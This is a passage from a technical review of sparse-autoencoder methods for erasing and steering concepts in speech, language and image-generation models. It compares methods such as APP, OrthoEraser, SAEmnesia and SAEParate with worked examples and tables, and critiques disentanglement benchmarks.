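| English, FLEURS | 9.6 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Chinese, FLEURS | 22.0 | 30.4 | 9.3 | 19.1 |
| Chinese, AISHELL-1 | 27.0 | 36.0 | 10.5 | 21.1 |

The team thinks performance on Chinese drops because the SAEs' training data contained no Chinese speech. That cannot explain why the error rate on clean English tripled in large-v3, since the training data included English speech from LibriSpeech. The damage probably varies a lot between layers. At the last layer of large-v3, the error rate on clean English was only 2.4 percent after the team edited ten features, so most of the damage must come from inserting SAEs at other layers.

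### Features that serve several concepts

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues measured how many features different concepts share. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE with the highest average values. About 18 percent of the distinct features listed appeared on all four lists, compared with 38 percent for the model's own neurons. So between 18 and 37 of the 80 SAE features on each list also appeared on the other three. The overlap was smaller for an SAE with about 65,000 features than for one with 16,000.

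Ranking by average value favours features that fire on nearly every word, so the lists would probably overlap less if they held only features that fire more on one part of speech than on the others. But with the lists as they are, zeroing the most active features for one part of speech in the smaller dictionary lowered the model's accuracy by 61.7 percentage points on that part of speech and by the same amount on the other three.

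A feature can also respond to one concept and still affect several. Mueller and colleagues found that steering one feature often changed other concepts. They distinguish this failure of independence from a failure of disjointness, in which the effects of steering two features interact. If the effects are disjoint but not independent, a researcher can predict the damage from a combined edit from the damage each feature does alone, but cannot avoid it.

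### Concepts that occur together

Even an SAE with one perfect feature per concept can lead a researcher to remove the wrong feature. Suppose 60 percent of the recordings with laughter also contain music, compared with 10 percent of the others, and a music feature has a value of 1 when music is present and 0 otherwise. Its Fisher score for laughter is 0.5² / (0.24 + 0.09) = 0.76. A feature that fires on a fifth of the laughter recordings and on nothing else scores only 0.25, so a researcher following the ranking would delete the music feature first. If music were equally common in both groups, the music feature would score zero. Balancing music across the groups before ranking the features would therefore fix the problem, but retraining the SAE would not.

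The overlap between sound and music features in HuBERT and Whisper may be an example of this. Aparin and colleagues suggest that many features for everyday sounds fire more often in music recordings than in the sound collections.

### How strength broke Whisper

The clearest evidence on strength comes from the experiment in which Aparin and colleagues shifted 100 features to reduce Whisper-small's false speech detections. For each recording, Whisper estimates the probability that it contains no speech. The researchers counted a false detection whenever that probability was below 0.5 for a recording without speech. They trained a logistic regression to predict false detections from the SAE's features, and chose the 100 features with the largest weights, positive or negative. They then changed the feature values *f* to

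f′ = f + α s

where *s* is −1 for a chosen feature with a positive weight, +1 for one with a negative weight, and 0 for all other features. The number α sets the strength. Since only 50 features are active in an average frame, most of the chosen 100 were probably at zero before the edit. At strength 3, such a feature moves to 3 or to −3, a value the encoder never produces.

The table shows the percentage of recordings in the three noise collections with false detections, and the word error rate on clean English speech. The researchers chose the 100 features using FSD50K.

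| Setting | Musan | FSD50K | WHAM | Average | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 33 | 27 | 51 | 37 | 5.1 |
| SAE inserted, no edit | 31 | 24 | 36 | 30 | 5.2 |
| Strength 1 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Strength 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 98.4 |

At strength 1, the edit removes most false detections and raises word error rate by 0.3 points. At strength 3, false detections nearly vanish, but Whisper makes almost as many errors as there are words. The researchers did not test strengths between 1 and 3, so the strength at which transcription breaks down is unknown.

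The 70 percent reduction they report is from 0.37 to 0.11. One of their tables labels the starting rate as Whisper with the SAE inserted, but their appendix gives the same rate for Whisper alone. Measured from Whisper with the SAE inserted, the reduction is about 60 percent. On WHAM, inserting the SAE accounts for 15 of the 37 points by which the rate fell. (The paper is also inconsistent about where the edit took place, giving both the last layer and the eighth.)

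The damage also depends on how many features are shifted. Shifting only the top ten at strength 3 gave a word error rate of 5.4 percent, with false detections at 14 to 24 percent. If the features' directions were perpendicular and had length 1, shifting *n* of them by α would move the activation by α√n. That distance is 10 for a hundred features at strength 1, 9.5 for ten features at strength 3, and 30 for a hundred features at strength 3. The first two edits did similarly little damage to transcription, and the third destroyed it.

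The choice of features also changed the result, so distance isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers chose the 100 features using Musan instead, strength 3 still cut false detections to between 1 and 4 percent, but the word error rate rose only to 13.9 percent. At strength 1, features chosen using WHAM did the most harm, with a word error rate of 6.4 percent. WHAM contains noisy recordings without intelligible speech, so the features linked to false detections there may include some for voices, which Whisper needs for real speech. That would be another case of concepts occurring together.

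### Activations that no input produces

A strong edit does harm because the later layers learned to process only the activations that real inputs produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for language models with realistic starting weights, adding a random vector to the activations almost surely gives activations that no prompt could produce, and argues that this also holds after training. But the result applies to tiny additions as well as large ones, and Whisper worked well at strength 1, so the damage must depend on how far and in which direction the edit moves the activation.

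*Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering by assuming that activations lie close to a small region of activation space, and that later layers decode them less reliably the further an edit pushes them from it. Some networks correct part of the shift themselves. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that moderate steering of a music generator gave tracks no worse than those from other methods, partly because some layers rescale the edited activations towards their usual range. It predicts that quality will fall more noticeably at much higher steering strengths.

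Setting a feature to zero can also produce an abnormal activation if the concept has a curved shape. Suppose a network represents compass headings as points on a circle of radius 1, and its SAE has one feature for each of north, east, south and west. North-east is the point (0.71, 0.71). Zeroing the east feature gives (0, 0.71), which lies inside the circle and matches no heading. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that this is one reason steering single features is often ineffective or brittle. On this view, a researcher would have to move all the features for the curve together.

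### The same edit at other layers and in other languages

Aparin, Popov and colleagues scaled each feature's shift to its typical value, which makes one strength setting mean roughly the same for strong and weak features:

f′ⱼ = fⱼ + α sⱼ f̄ⱼ

Here f̄ⱼ is the feature's average value on reference recordings. They also counted hallucinations more broadly, including any recording without speech for which Whisper's text had a high enough average probability. On this measure, Whisper-small's rate is 72.6 percent before any features are shifted, so neither the rates nor the strengths are comparable with the earlier ones. The table shows the results of shifting 25 features at strength 3 in different layers of Whisper-small.

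| Layer edited | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, clean English | Character error rate, Chinese (FLEURS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 3.5 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 124.0 | 750.8 |
| 11 | 38.1 | 4.1 | 33.6 |
| 12 | 14.1 | 4.5 | 79.0 |

(Error rates can exceed 100 percent because words or characters that Whisper adds count as errors.)

They tuned the edit's strength on the last layer and warn that it may not suit the others. At layer 1, the edit nearly eliminated hallucinations, but only by ruining transcription. At layer 12, it raised the error rate on clean English by one percentage point but left Whisper barely able to transcribe Chinese. Large-v3 showed the same pattern with ten features at its last layer. The hallucination rate fell from 86.9 to 29.0 percent, while the error rate rose from 2.1 to 2.4 percent on clean English and from 9.3 to 42.9 percent on Chinese.

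Steering without an SAE also damages Chinese transcription. Adding the difference between two average activations at the last layer of Whisper-small raised the Chinese error rate from 22.0 to 32.3 percent. The first Whisper experiment tested transcription only in English, where it got 0.3 points worse, so it may have missed similar damage in other languages.

Multiplying the chosen features by a constant is gentler than adding a shift, because it leaves features at zero unchanged. It preserved English transcription better when the team edited many features, but it reduced hallucinations less when they edited few. They kept the additive method.

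Researchers usually find these side effects by making the edit and testing the network. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) instead tries to predict from the SAE, before the edit is made, how stable it will be and how far its effects will spread.

### Suppressing only the values typical of the concept

Zeroing treats every value of a feature alike, even when some values are typical of the target concept and others are typical of something else. Fereidouni and colleagues' method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), reduces each value according to how strongly it points to the target. For a feature with value *x*, it first computes

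π(x) = p(x | target) / [p(x | concept 1) + … + p(x | concept k)]

where p(x | c) is how often the feature takes values near *x* on inputs with concept *c*, and the sum includes the target. This is the probability that *x* came from the target if all *k* concepts are equally common. The method then replaces *x* with (1 − π(x)) × x, but only if *x* lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the feature's average on the target. Other values stay as they are, because there are too few examples to estimate their probabilities.

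Suppose there are four concepts, and a feature's values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 on each. The mean is 3 on the target concept and 1 on each of the other three.

| Value | π | Value after APP | Value after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | not used | 6.00 | 0 |

A value typical of the other concepts hardly changes, while a value typical of the target loses most of its size. But a value of 2, which is equally likely under all four concepts, loses a quarter of its size, and a value of 6, which is the strongest evidence in the table for the target, does not change.

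The researchers tested APP on Gemma-2-2B, editing the last layer before the model predicted a label. The table compares it with zeroing the most active features, using an SAE with about 65,000 features. The first number in each pair is the accuracy lost on the target concept, and the second is the average loss on the other concepts, both in percentage points. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so a smaller rise is better.

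| Labels | Zeroing: target, others | APP: target, others | Perplexity rise, zeroing | Perplexity rise, APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 67.6, 67.6 | 58.1, 27.8 | 1.71 | 0.34 |
| News topics | 67.4, 7.1 | 62.4, 2.2 | 4.76 | 0.23 |
| Emotions | 41.5, 29.5 | 26.8, 3.6 | 5.46 | 0.08 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 41.3, 13.8 | 41.1, 1.2 | 3.89 | 0.11 |
| Types of name | 55.3, 17.1 | 54.1, 3.3 | 3.05 | 0.16 |

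APP did much less damage in every case. It kept almost all of the effect on the target for encyclopedia categories and types of name, but lost about a third of it for emotions. AURA, a rival method that multiplies all of a feature's values by one fixed factor, removed more of the emotions (37.4 points) and did about the same damage to the others, but it raised perplexity by 0.29.

Graded edits also seem to make better use of SAEs. Across two versions of the comparison, five datasets and four SAEs, APP was more selective when applied to SAE features than to the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 19 for zeroing. APP did more damage to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where editing SAE features raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1, depending on the dataset.

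APP leaves traces of the concept by design, and the tests might miss them. The researchers measured the model's own labels but did not retrain a probe on the edited features, and such a probe might still detect the concept from the remaining values. As with all the methods, they also excluded every feature that fired on less than a tenth of the target's examples, so an absorbed feature such as the one for New York would not be edited. Since APP can change every feature above that threshold, the number of features it edits is a poor measure of how many carry the concept.

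*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole activations. A classifier estimates how strongly each word or image region resembles the unwanted material, and the method scales its edit in proportion. Harmless parts of the input stay nearly unchanged, but so does any unwanted material the classifier misses.

### Steering the edit around other features

*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for image generators, changes the direction of the edit instead of its strength. It looks for features that a deletion would disturb and removes from the edit any component along their directions.

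1. Find the target's features. For nudity, they multiplied how often each feature fired by its average value, on sensitive and on harmless prompts, and chose the features with the largest difference.
2. Find the coupled features. They subtracted the target's features from the activation, ran the SAE's encoder on the result, and measured how much every other feature changed. The features that changed most became the protected set.
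3. Project the edit. If *d* is the sum of the target features' directions, each multiplied by its value, the method computes

d* = (I − QQᵀ) d  and  h̃ = h − λ d*

where *h* is the activation, *I* is the identity matrix, and the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected features' directions. Multiplying by QQᵀ extracts the part of *d* that lies along those directions, so subtracting it leaves an edit at right angles to all of them.

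In the toy network from the first worked example, the laughter feature has a value of 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so *d* is (1.2, 1.6, 0). Protecting the voice feature, which points along (1, 0, 0), reduces the edit to (0, 1.6, 0). With λ = 1, the activation changes from (4.5, 2.0, 1.0) to (4.5, 0.4, 1.0). The voice signal is intact because the first number stays at 4.5, whereas ordinary ablation, with the reconstruction error kept, lowered it to 3.3.

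Projection makes removal less complete. Along laughter's own direction, ordinary ablation lowers the activation by 2, while the projected edit lowers it by only 1.28. A larger λ can make up the difference, but it pushes the activation further from its usual range. In the experiments, values of λ below 3 left some nudity in the pictures, and values above 3 began to change their content. If a target's direction lay entirely within the span of the protected directions, *d** would be zero and no value of λ could remove the target.

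The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an SAE of 3,072 features. A detector counted exposed body parts in pictures generated from a standard set of unsafe prompts. For ordinary prompts, the CLIP score measures how well the pictures match the prompts, and the FID compares the pictures with the original model's.

| Edit | Exposed body parts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
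| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Suppress the target's features directly | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Suppress only the coupled features | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

Suppressing the coupled features alone damaged ordinary pictures and removed little nudity, which suggests that those features carry other content. The comparison with direct suppression is less reliable because its three results are identical to those the paper lists for SNCE, a rival method that edits one or a few neurons. That row may not show the effect of suppressing the same features without projection. OrthoEraser's edit also falls to zero when none of the target's features fire, which may explain much of the low FID on ordinary prompts.

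The protected set can include part of the target concept. The method treats every feature outside the first list as harmless, including any nudity feature that fell just short of the cutoff. Such a feature probably overlaps with the listed ones, so its value would shift a lot in the second step, and the method would then protect it.

Results from other tests are consistent with some of the concept remaining. After the edit, a classifier still flagged 15.6 percent of pictures from violent prompts, down from 40.1 percent. Prompts designed to bring nudity back succeeded 2.7 percent of the time in the Ring-A-Bell collection, down from 83.1 percent, and 34.6 percent of the time in the P4D collection, down from 98.7 percent.

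## Can training give each concept its own feature?

Training with labels can concentrate much of a concept in one chosen feature, but it doesn't reliably remove the concept from the others. Researchers have removed labeled objects from an image generator's pictures by changing one to four features per object. Changing so few features works less well for concepts without labels and for combinations such as dogs in a cartoon style. Only one of the three methods below was tested by retraining probes on the remaining features. In that test, the speaker's identity nearly disappeared in one collection of recordings but partly remained in another.

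### What ordinary training rewards

Ordinary training rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction, which can favour feature splitting. Suppose one dictionary has a single laughter feature, and another has separate features for giggles and loud laughs that point in the same direction as the single feature. On any frame with laughter, each dictionary activates one feature and produces the same reconstruction, so training does not favour the single feature. If giggles and loud laughs differ even slightly, the split dictionary can give each its own direction and reconstruct both better.

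Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, tested whether training can give each concept its own feature, using GPT-2 and questions about invented people. The concepts were six kinds of fact, such as a person's birth city or employer. The researchers measured each concept's mutual information gap, which is how much more the most informative feature reveals about the concept than the second most informative one. In an ordinary SAE, the gap was 0.000 for all six concepts, which can mean that no feature carries the concept or that several carry it equally well.

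They also estimated how many features each concept uses. The ordinary SAE used hundreds to thousands per concept, and an SAE trained with labels used about one. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because the paper's measure counts only six features in the SAE trained with labels. These are the features reserved for the concepts, and the 10,000 others are left out, so the result could never have exceeded six. The ordinary SAE's count probably includes features that fire on every question, whatever its concept.

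Yang and colleagues caution that the one-to-one match comes from their training objective and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the facts.

### Tying each concept to one feature

The *SAEmnesia* researchers began with an ordinary SAE for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of UnlearnCanvas's 20 objects and 50 styles, they picked the feature with the highest SAeUron score and trained the SAE further with the loss

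L = L_SAE + 3 (L_assign + 0.1 L_decorr) + 0.01 L₁

L_SAE is the ordinary loss and L₁ penalises total activity. L_decorr is the average correlation between the features assigned to objects and those assigned to styles. L_assign rewards the chosen feature for firing. For an activation with one labelled concept, it is

L_assign = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−v))]

where *v* is the feature's value before the SAE discards all but the 32 largest. The loss is 0.69 when *v* is 0, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5. The labels cost nothing, because they come from the prompts that generated the pictures.

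The extra training made the chosen features stand out more. The top score for flowers rose from 0.017 to 0.040, and the average multiplier needed to remove an object shrank from −21 to −7. SAEmnesia also searches only seven strengths per object, while SAeUron searches 210 combinations (30 choices of features at seven strengths).

However, L_assign considers only the features assigned to concepts that are present, so it doesn't directly penalise the dog feature for firing on cats, or an unassigned feature for firing on dogs. L_decorr doesn't help, because it compares objects with styles, not with other objects. At 10 of the 50 denoising steps, the most active feature for cats was also the most active for dogs, the same number as in SAeUron. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the best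 feature for a concept may itself best match a different concept.

The researchers also tried a loss that makes the assigned feature compete with every other feature. Cats and dogs then never shared a top feature, but when an object was removed, the right style survived in only 57.7 percent of other pictures, compared with 88.6 percent for the chosen version. (The competing version also had no style labels, which may explain part of the drop.)

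### Separating whole patterns of features

SAEParate, the method in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, does not assign features to concepts. It compares patterns across the entire dictionary. For each picture at each denoising step, it adds up the feature values of all patches, giving more weight to patches that the generator links to the concept's words, and scales the result to length 1. If *uᵢ* is the pattern for picture *i* and *uⱼ* is the pattern for another picture of the same concept, the added loss for that pair is

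−ln [ exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / 0.07) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · uₖ / 0.07) ]

where the sum runs over every other picture in the batch. Suppose a batch contains two cats and a dog, and the cats' patterns have a similarity of 0.9. If the dog's similarity to the first cat is 0.8, the loss for that cat is 0.21. If it is 0.1, the loss is about 0.00001. Feature values are never negative, so two patterns can have a similarity of 0 only if no feature is active in both. The loss therefore pushes different concepts towards separate sets of features, but each set can be of any size.

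SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder. In a trial with an eighth of the training prompts, an ordinary SAE removed 58 percent of target objects. The contrast loss alone raised this to 84 percent, the extra layer alone lowered it to 48 percent, and the two together raised it to 96 percent. But reconstruction got worse, with the share of variation the SAE failed to capture rising from 17 to 22 percent.

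The table gives results for removing objects on UnlearnCanvas, as percentages of images. SAeUron appears twice because the two papers report very different results for it.

| Method | Features per object | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, as run for *SAEmnesia* | chosen by search | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAeUron, its own published scores | chosen by search | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
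| SAEmnesia | 1 | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
| SAEParate | 1 to 4 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

SAEmnesia reports a gain of 9.2 points over SAeUron, but the gain is only about 1.5 points against SAeUron's published scores. When the SAEParate team retrained SAeUron on its original schedule, they got an average of 89.4, close to the published figure. SAEParate's lead of about five points is therefore more reliable, and its method doesn't require a single feature per concept. It used one feature only for fish, jellyfish and statues, and averaged 2.4 features over the 20 objects. The team chose these numbers by testing several on validation prompts, so they aren't the smallest numbers that would work.

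### Concepts without labels

Both groups trained their SAEs on half of the 50 styles and then tried to remove the other half. SAEmnesia did this by steering the highest-scoring feature for each new style. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier no longer recognised the target style.

| Method | Unseen styles removed | SAeUron in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 53.1 | 50.7 |
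| SAEParate | 72.6 | 51.0 |

With labels for all 50 styles, SAEmnesia removed 96.6 percent. The *SAEmnesia* paper takes the result for unseen styles as evidence that its mapping transfers to new concepts, but the method beat SAeUron by only 2.4 points and left nearly half of the targets recognisable. SAEParate transfers better, possibly because keeping known styles apart also separates unknown ones. All the methods damaged other styles in this test, which the classifier recognised in only 67 to 70 percent of images.

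Nudity is a partial case because *SAEmnesia*'s labels for it came from only two prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman". SAEmnesia suppressed two features and left 9 nudity detections, while SAeUron suppressed 205 and left 18. Suppressing the second feature made a large difference, but the researchers also changed the multiplier from −49 to −600 at the same time, which may account for some of the improvement. The comparison therefore doesn't show that nudity needs exactly two features.

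Labels can help even when they are coarse or scarce. Using two labels, one for golden retrievers and one shared by 13 other breeds, the SAEParate team removed every golden retriever and kept 77 percent of the other dogs. SAeUron removed 75 percent of the golden retrievers and kept 33 percent of the other dogs. In a small experiment with colours, *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) reports that labels on 0.08 percent of the training samples were enough to organise the network's internal space.

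Someone still has to name the concepts in advance. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, but a feature trained to match a label can't reveal a concept that nobody labeled. *SAEmnesia* assigned 70 concepts and says that assignments are unlikely to stay stable and separate with 20,000 or more.

### Combinations of concepts

A harder test is to remove one object in one style, such as cartoon dogs, while keeping other cartoons and other dogs. SAEParate adapted SAEmnesia to this task by treating each object-style pair as a single concept with its own feature. Its own method counted two pictures as the same concept only if both object and style matched, and gave four times the usual weight to pictures that matched on just one. The numbers are percentages of images.

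| Method | Target pair removed | Same style, other objects kept | Same object, other styles kept | Unrelated pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

Removing SAEmnesia's single feature for an object-style pair usually erased the pair, but it nearly always erased the same object in other styles too. A feature meant for "dogs in a cartoon style" seems to have become largely a dog feature. SAEmnesia was not designed for pairs, and these results come from a rival team's adaptation of it.

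SAEParate did much better, but erasing each pair still took more than one feature. Of the 50 pairs, 47 took two to five features, and the other three took 11, 12 and 13. The researchers also trained on these 50 pairs, drawing at least a fifth of every batch from them. The result therefore shows that training can separate combinations chosen beforehand, but not how well it would separate a pair chosen afterwards.

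Removing several objects one after another causes cumulative damage. After nine objects, SAEmnesia had removed 92.4 percent of the targets but kept only 60.9 percent of what was meant to stay, while SAeUron had removed 64 percent and kept 48.4 percent. In a separate test with five objects, SAEParate kept 87.7 percent and SAeUron only 5 percent. SAEParate's removal rate varied, though, from 66.7 percent for butterflies to 98 percent for buildings.

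### What the other features still hold

Neither *SAEmnesia* nor the SAEParate paper reports a probe retrained after removal. They test whether a few features are enough to detect a concept. In *SAEmnesia*, a classifier using only the top feature for an object did almost as well as one using all the features. The SAEParate paper reports high accuracy for a probe trained on the top one or two features for each object, but the probe could use the selected features for all 20 objects, so even the smallest version may have had 20 features. The vowel experiment in HuBERT showed that a concept may still be readable after a thousand features are deleted, even if one feature is enough to detect it.

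Adversarial prompts give indirect evidence that part of a concept remains after erasure. Under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, the share of pictures in which a classifier failed to find the erased object fell from 97.6 to 57.5 percent for SAEmnesia and from 94.9 to 49.7 percent for SAEParate. Both did better than SAeUron, but the classifier still found the erased object in about half of their pictures.

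Researchers working on speech have run the stricter test. Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, divided an SAE's 5,120 features into a content group, for the sounds being spoken, and a speaker group, for identity, emotion, pitch and loudness. In one version they fixed the groups at 4,096 and 1,024 features. In the other, the SAE learned the assignment during the first 4,000 training steps and then kept it. The loss is

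L = L_SAE + L_task + L_adv

L_task trains a classifier on each group to predict the information that group should hold. L_adv trains classifiers called adversaries to predict information the group should not hold, such as the speaker's identity from the content group. Each adversary's training signal reaches the SAE with its sign reversed, so the SAE learns to make the adversary's predictions worse.

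The researchers then discarded the adversaries and trained new probes on each group. Probing the content group alone is equivalent to deleting every speaker feature and retraining the probe on the rest. The table gives results for SPEAR, one of the two speech networks they used, on LibriSpeech (people reading books aloud) and MSP-Podcast. Random guessing would identify the speaker 0.4 percent of the time on LibriSpeech and 0.14 percent on MSP-Podcast.

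| Features probed | LibriSpeech: sounds wrong (%) | LibriSpeech: speaker identified (%) | Podcasts: sounds wrong (%) | Podcasts: speaker identified (%) | Podcasts: emotion recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, all features | 6.0 | 99.6 | 32.4 | 61.7 | 65.3 |
| Fixed groups, content | 10.0 | 6.2 | 30.6 | 20.7 | 51.7 |
| Fixed groups, speaker | 99.6 | 99.8 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 |
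| Learned groups, content | 8.9 | 0.6 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 60.3 |
| Learned groups, speaker | 80.3 | 99.8 | 89.2 | 73.8 | 67.9 |

On LibriSpeech, the learned content group revealed almost nothing about who was speaking. On podcasts, the content groups were still enough to identify the speaker from among 700 people 21 to 32 percent of the time, over a hundred times better than guessing, and emotion was only partly suppressed. The content group also lost much less information about loudness than about pitch. With fixed groups, the correlation between a probe's predictions and the true loudness fell from 0.94 to 0.78, while the correlation for pitch fell from 0.58 to 0.12. Some loudness may be impossible to separate from content, since vowels are usually louder than consonants. Learned groups hid the speaker better than fixed groups in SPEAR, but in WavLM they left 14.8 percent of LibriSpeech speakers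 identifiable, compared with 0.8 percent for fixed groups.

The adversaries suppressed most of the unwanted information. When Guta and colleagues trained fixed groups without them, a probe on the content group identified the speaker 99.8 percent of the time, because L_task had added the speaker's identity to the speaker group without removing it from the content group. Similarly, *AlignSAE* uses a loss that penalizes correlation between the reserved features and the rest. Changing a reserved feature switched GPT-2's answer to the intended one in 84.7 percent of cases with this penalty and 4.6 percent without it. SAEmnesia's loss rewards the chosen feature but has no comparable term for removing the concept from the unassigned features, so a retrained probe would probably still detect the erased object in them.

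Guta and colleagues also swapped speaker features between 250 pairs of recordings by different people. A classifier then identified the new speaker in 97 to 98 percent of cases, while about 99 percent of the speech sounds stayed the same. They ran the classifiers on decoded activations and did not generate audio.

This is separation between two broad groups, so it doesn't show how many features a single concept takes. Deleting the fixed speaker group removes 1,024 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and removes emotion and pitch along with the speaker's identity. The probes were also tested only on the features, and the reconstruction error, which was more than twice as large as in the ordinary SAE, could contain more of the speaker's voice. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found in a small artificial network that even when a separately trained probe fails to detect a property, the information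 is not guaranteed to be gone.

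## Does a small number show that concepts are disentangled?

A small number is weak evidence of disentanglement on its own. If a dictionary gives each concept a few features of its own, removing those few is enough to erase the concept. But the number can also be small because the removed features serve several concepts, or because the test for the target concept is too easy to fail. Some scores also account for damage to other concepts. In 2026, two of these scores failed basic reliability checks, and a third barely separated trained SAEs from partly random ones.

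### Two readings of the same counts

Aparin and colleagues treat their feature counts as small in the abstract but as large in the body of the paper. In the abstract, they write that SAE features "disentangle" sounds "effectively", on the grounds that erasing a concept takes "only" 19 to 27 percent of the features. In the body, they explain the large counts for speech by redundancy and by information spread over many features.

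The two readings are compatible if disentanglement means modularity. Erasing the letter "A" took 1,152 features, so "A" is not compact in this dictionary. The evidence for modularity is that about 500 more features could be removed before the other vowels degraded. An SAE that lost "A" after 100 removals and the other vowels after 90 would have a smaller count but worse separation. The word "only" therefore puts the emphasis on the count, when it should be on the margin between losing "A" and losing the other vowels.

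Since near-duplicate features are rare in this SAE, the "redundancy" must come from different features that each carry some of the same information.

### A score for compactness alone

Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed a score for compactness, which they called completeness. A researcher trains a model to predict the concept from all *D* features and records how much the model relies on each one. If pᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total, the score is

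C = 1 + Σᵢ pᵢ log_D pᵢ

The score is 1 when the model relies on a single feature and 0 when it relies on all of them equally. The table shows the score when a given number of features share the importance equally and the rest have none.

| Features sharing the importance | Score, dictionary of 6,144 | Score, dictionary of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
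| 1,152 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The completeness score depends on the dictionary size, as a percentage of features does. It also depends on the prediction model, since some models, such as Lasso, may use only one of several equally informative features. Eastwood and Williams scored completeness and modularity separately instead of inferring one from the other.

### SHIFT and its automated form

Marks and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, to repair a biased classifier. In one experiment, the classifier learns to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training set is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier can use gender instead of profession. A person then looks through the SAE features that influence the classifier and ablates those related to gender. If the classifier gets better at recognising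 professions in a balanced set of biographies, the SAE has kept gender and profession at least partly separate.

Karvonen and colleagues turned this into an automatic test in 2024, now known as Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read the texts on which each feature fired most strongly and rated how closely the feature related to each concept. Its agreement with their own ratings was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A cheaper version skips the language model and ablates the features with the highest attribution scores for a probe trained on the unwanted concept. The score is

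S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

where A_biased is the biased probe's accuracy on the wanted concept before the ablation, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a complete repair.

The table gives Karvonen and colleagues' best results from any SAE. Each cell shows the biased probe's accuracy, in percent, on balanced biographies before and after the ablation.

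| Model and professions | Concept removed | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | Gender | 77 → 52 | 72 → 91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | Gender | 86 → 53 | 63 → 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | Profession | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | Profession | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 |

If an ideal probe had 95 percent accuracy, the score in the first row would be (91 − 72) / (95 − 72) = 0.83.

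Before the ablation, the two accuracies in each row average about 75 percent. A biased probe can't average more than that, because gender and profession point to opposite answers in half of the balanced biographies, so the probe must be wrong about one of them. Pythia's probes relied more on gender, but Gemma's relied more on profession, so for Gemma the researchers removed profession and measured how accurately the probe predicted gender.

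SCR tests both properties to some extent. The unwanted concept has to be in the few features that the researcher ablates, and the wanted concept has to survive. But the biased probe is fixed, so an accuracy of 52 percent on gender doesn't show that gender is gone. SCR also checks for damage to only one other concept.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs data in which two concepts go together. Karvonen and colleagues designed Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) to work on any text sorted into classes. It uses one probe per class and ablates the features for one class at a time. The score is the average accuracy that the targeted probes lose minus the average that the others lose. This is the version that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes. (The formula in the 2024 paper has maxima in place of the averages.)

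In this invented example, four balanced probes each start at 95 percent accuracy, and the researcher ablates 50 features per profession. The cells show how many percentage points of accuracy each probe loses.

| Features ablated for | Professor probe | Nurse probe | Architect probe | Journalist probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 30 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Nurse | 3 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Architect | 5 | 1 | 26 | 3 |
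| Journalist | 8 | 2 | 5 | 24 |

The targeted probes lose (30 + 40 + 26 + 24) / 4 = 30 points on average. The twelve other cells average 42 / 12 = 3.5 points. The TPP score is 30 − 3.5 = 26.5 points, or 0.265.

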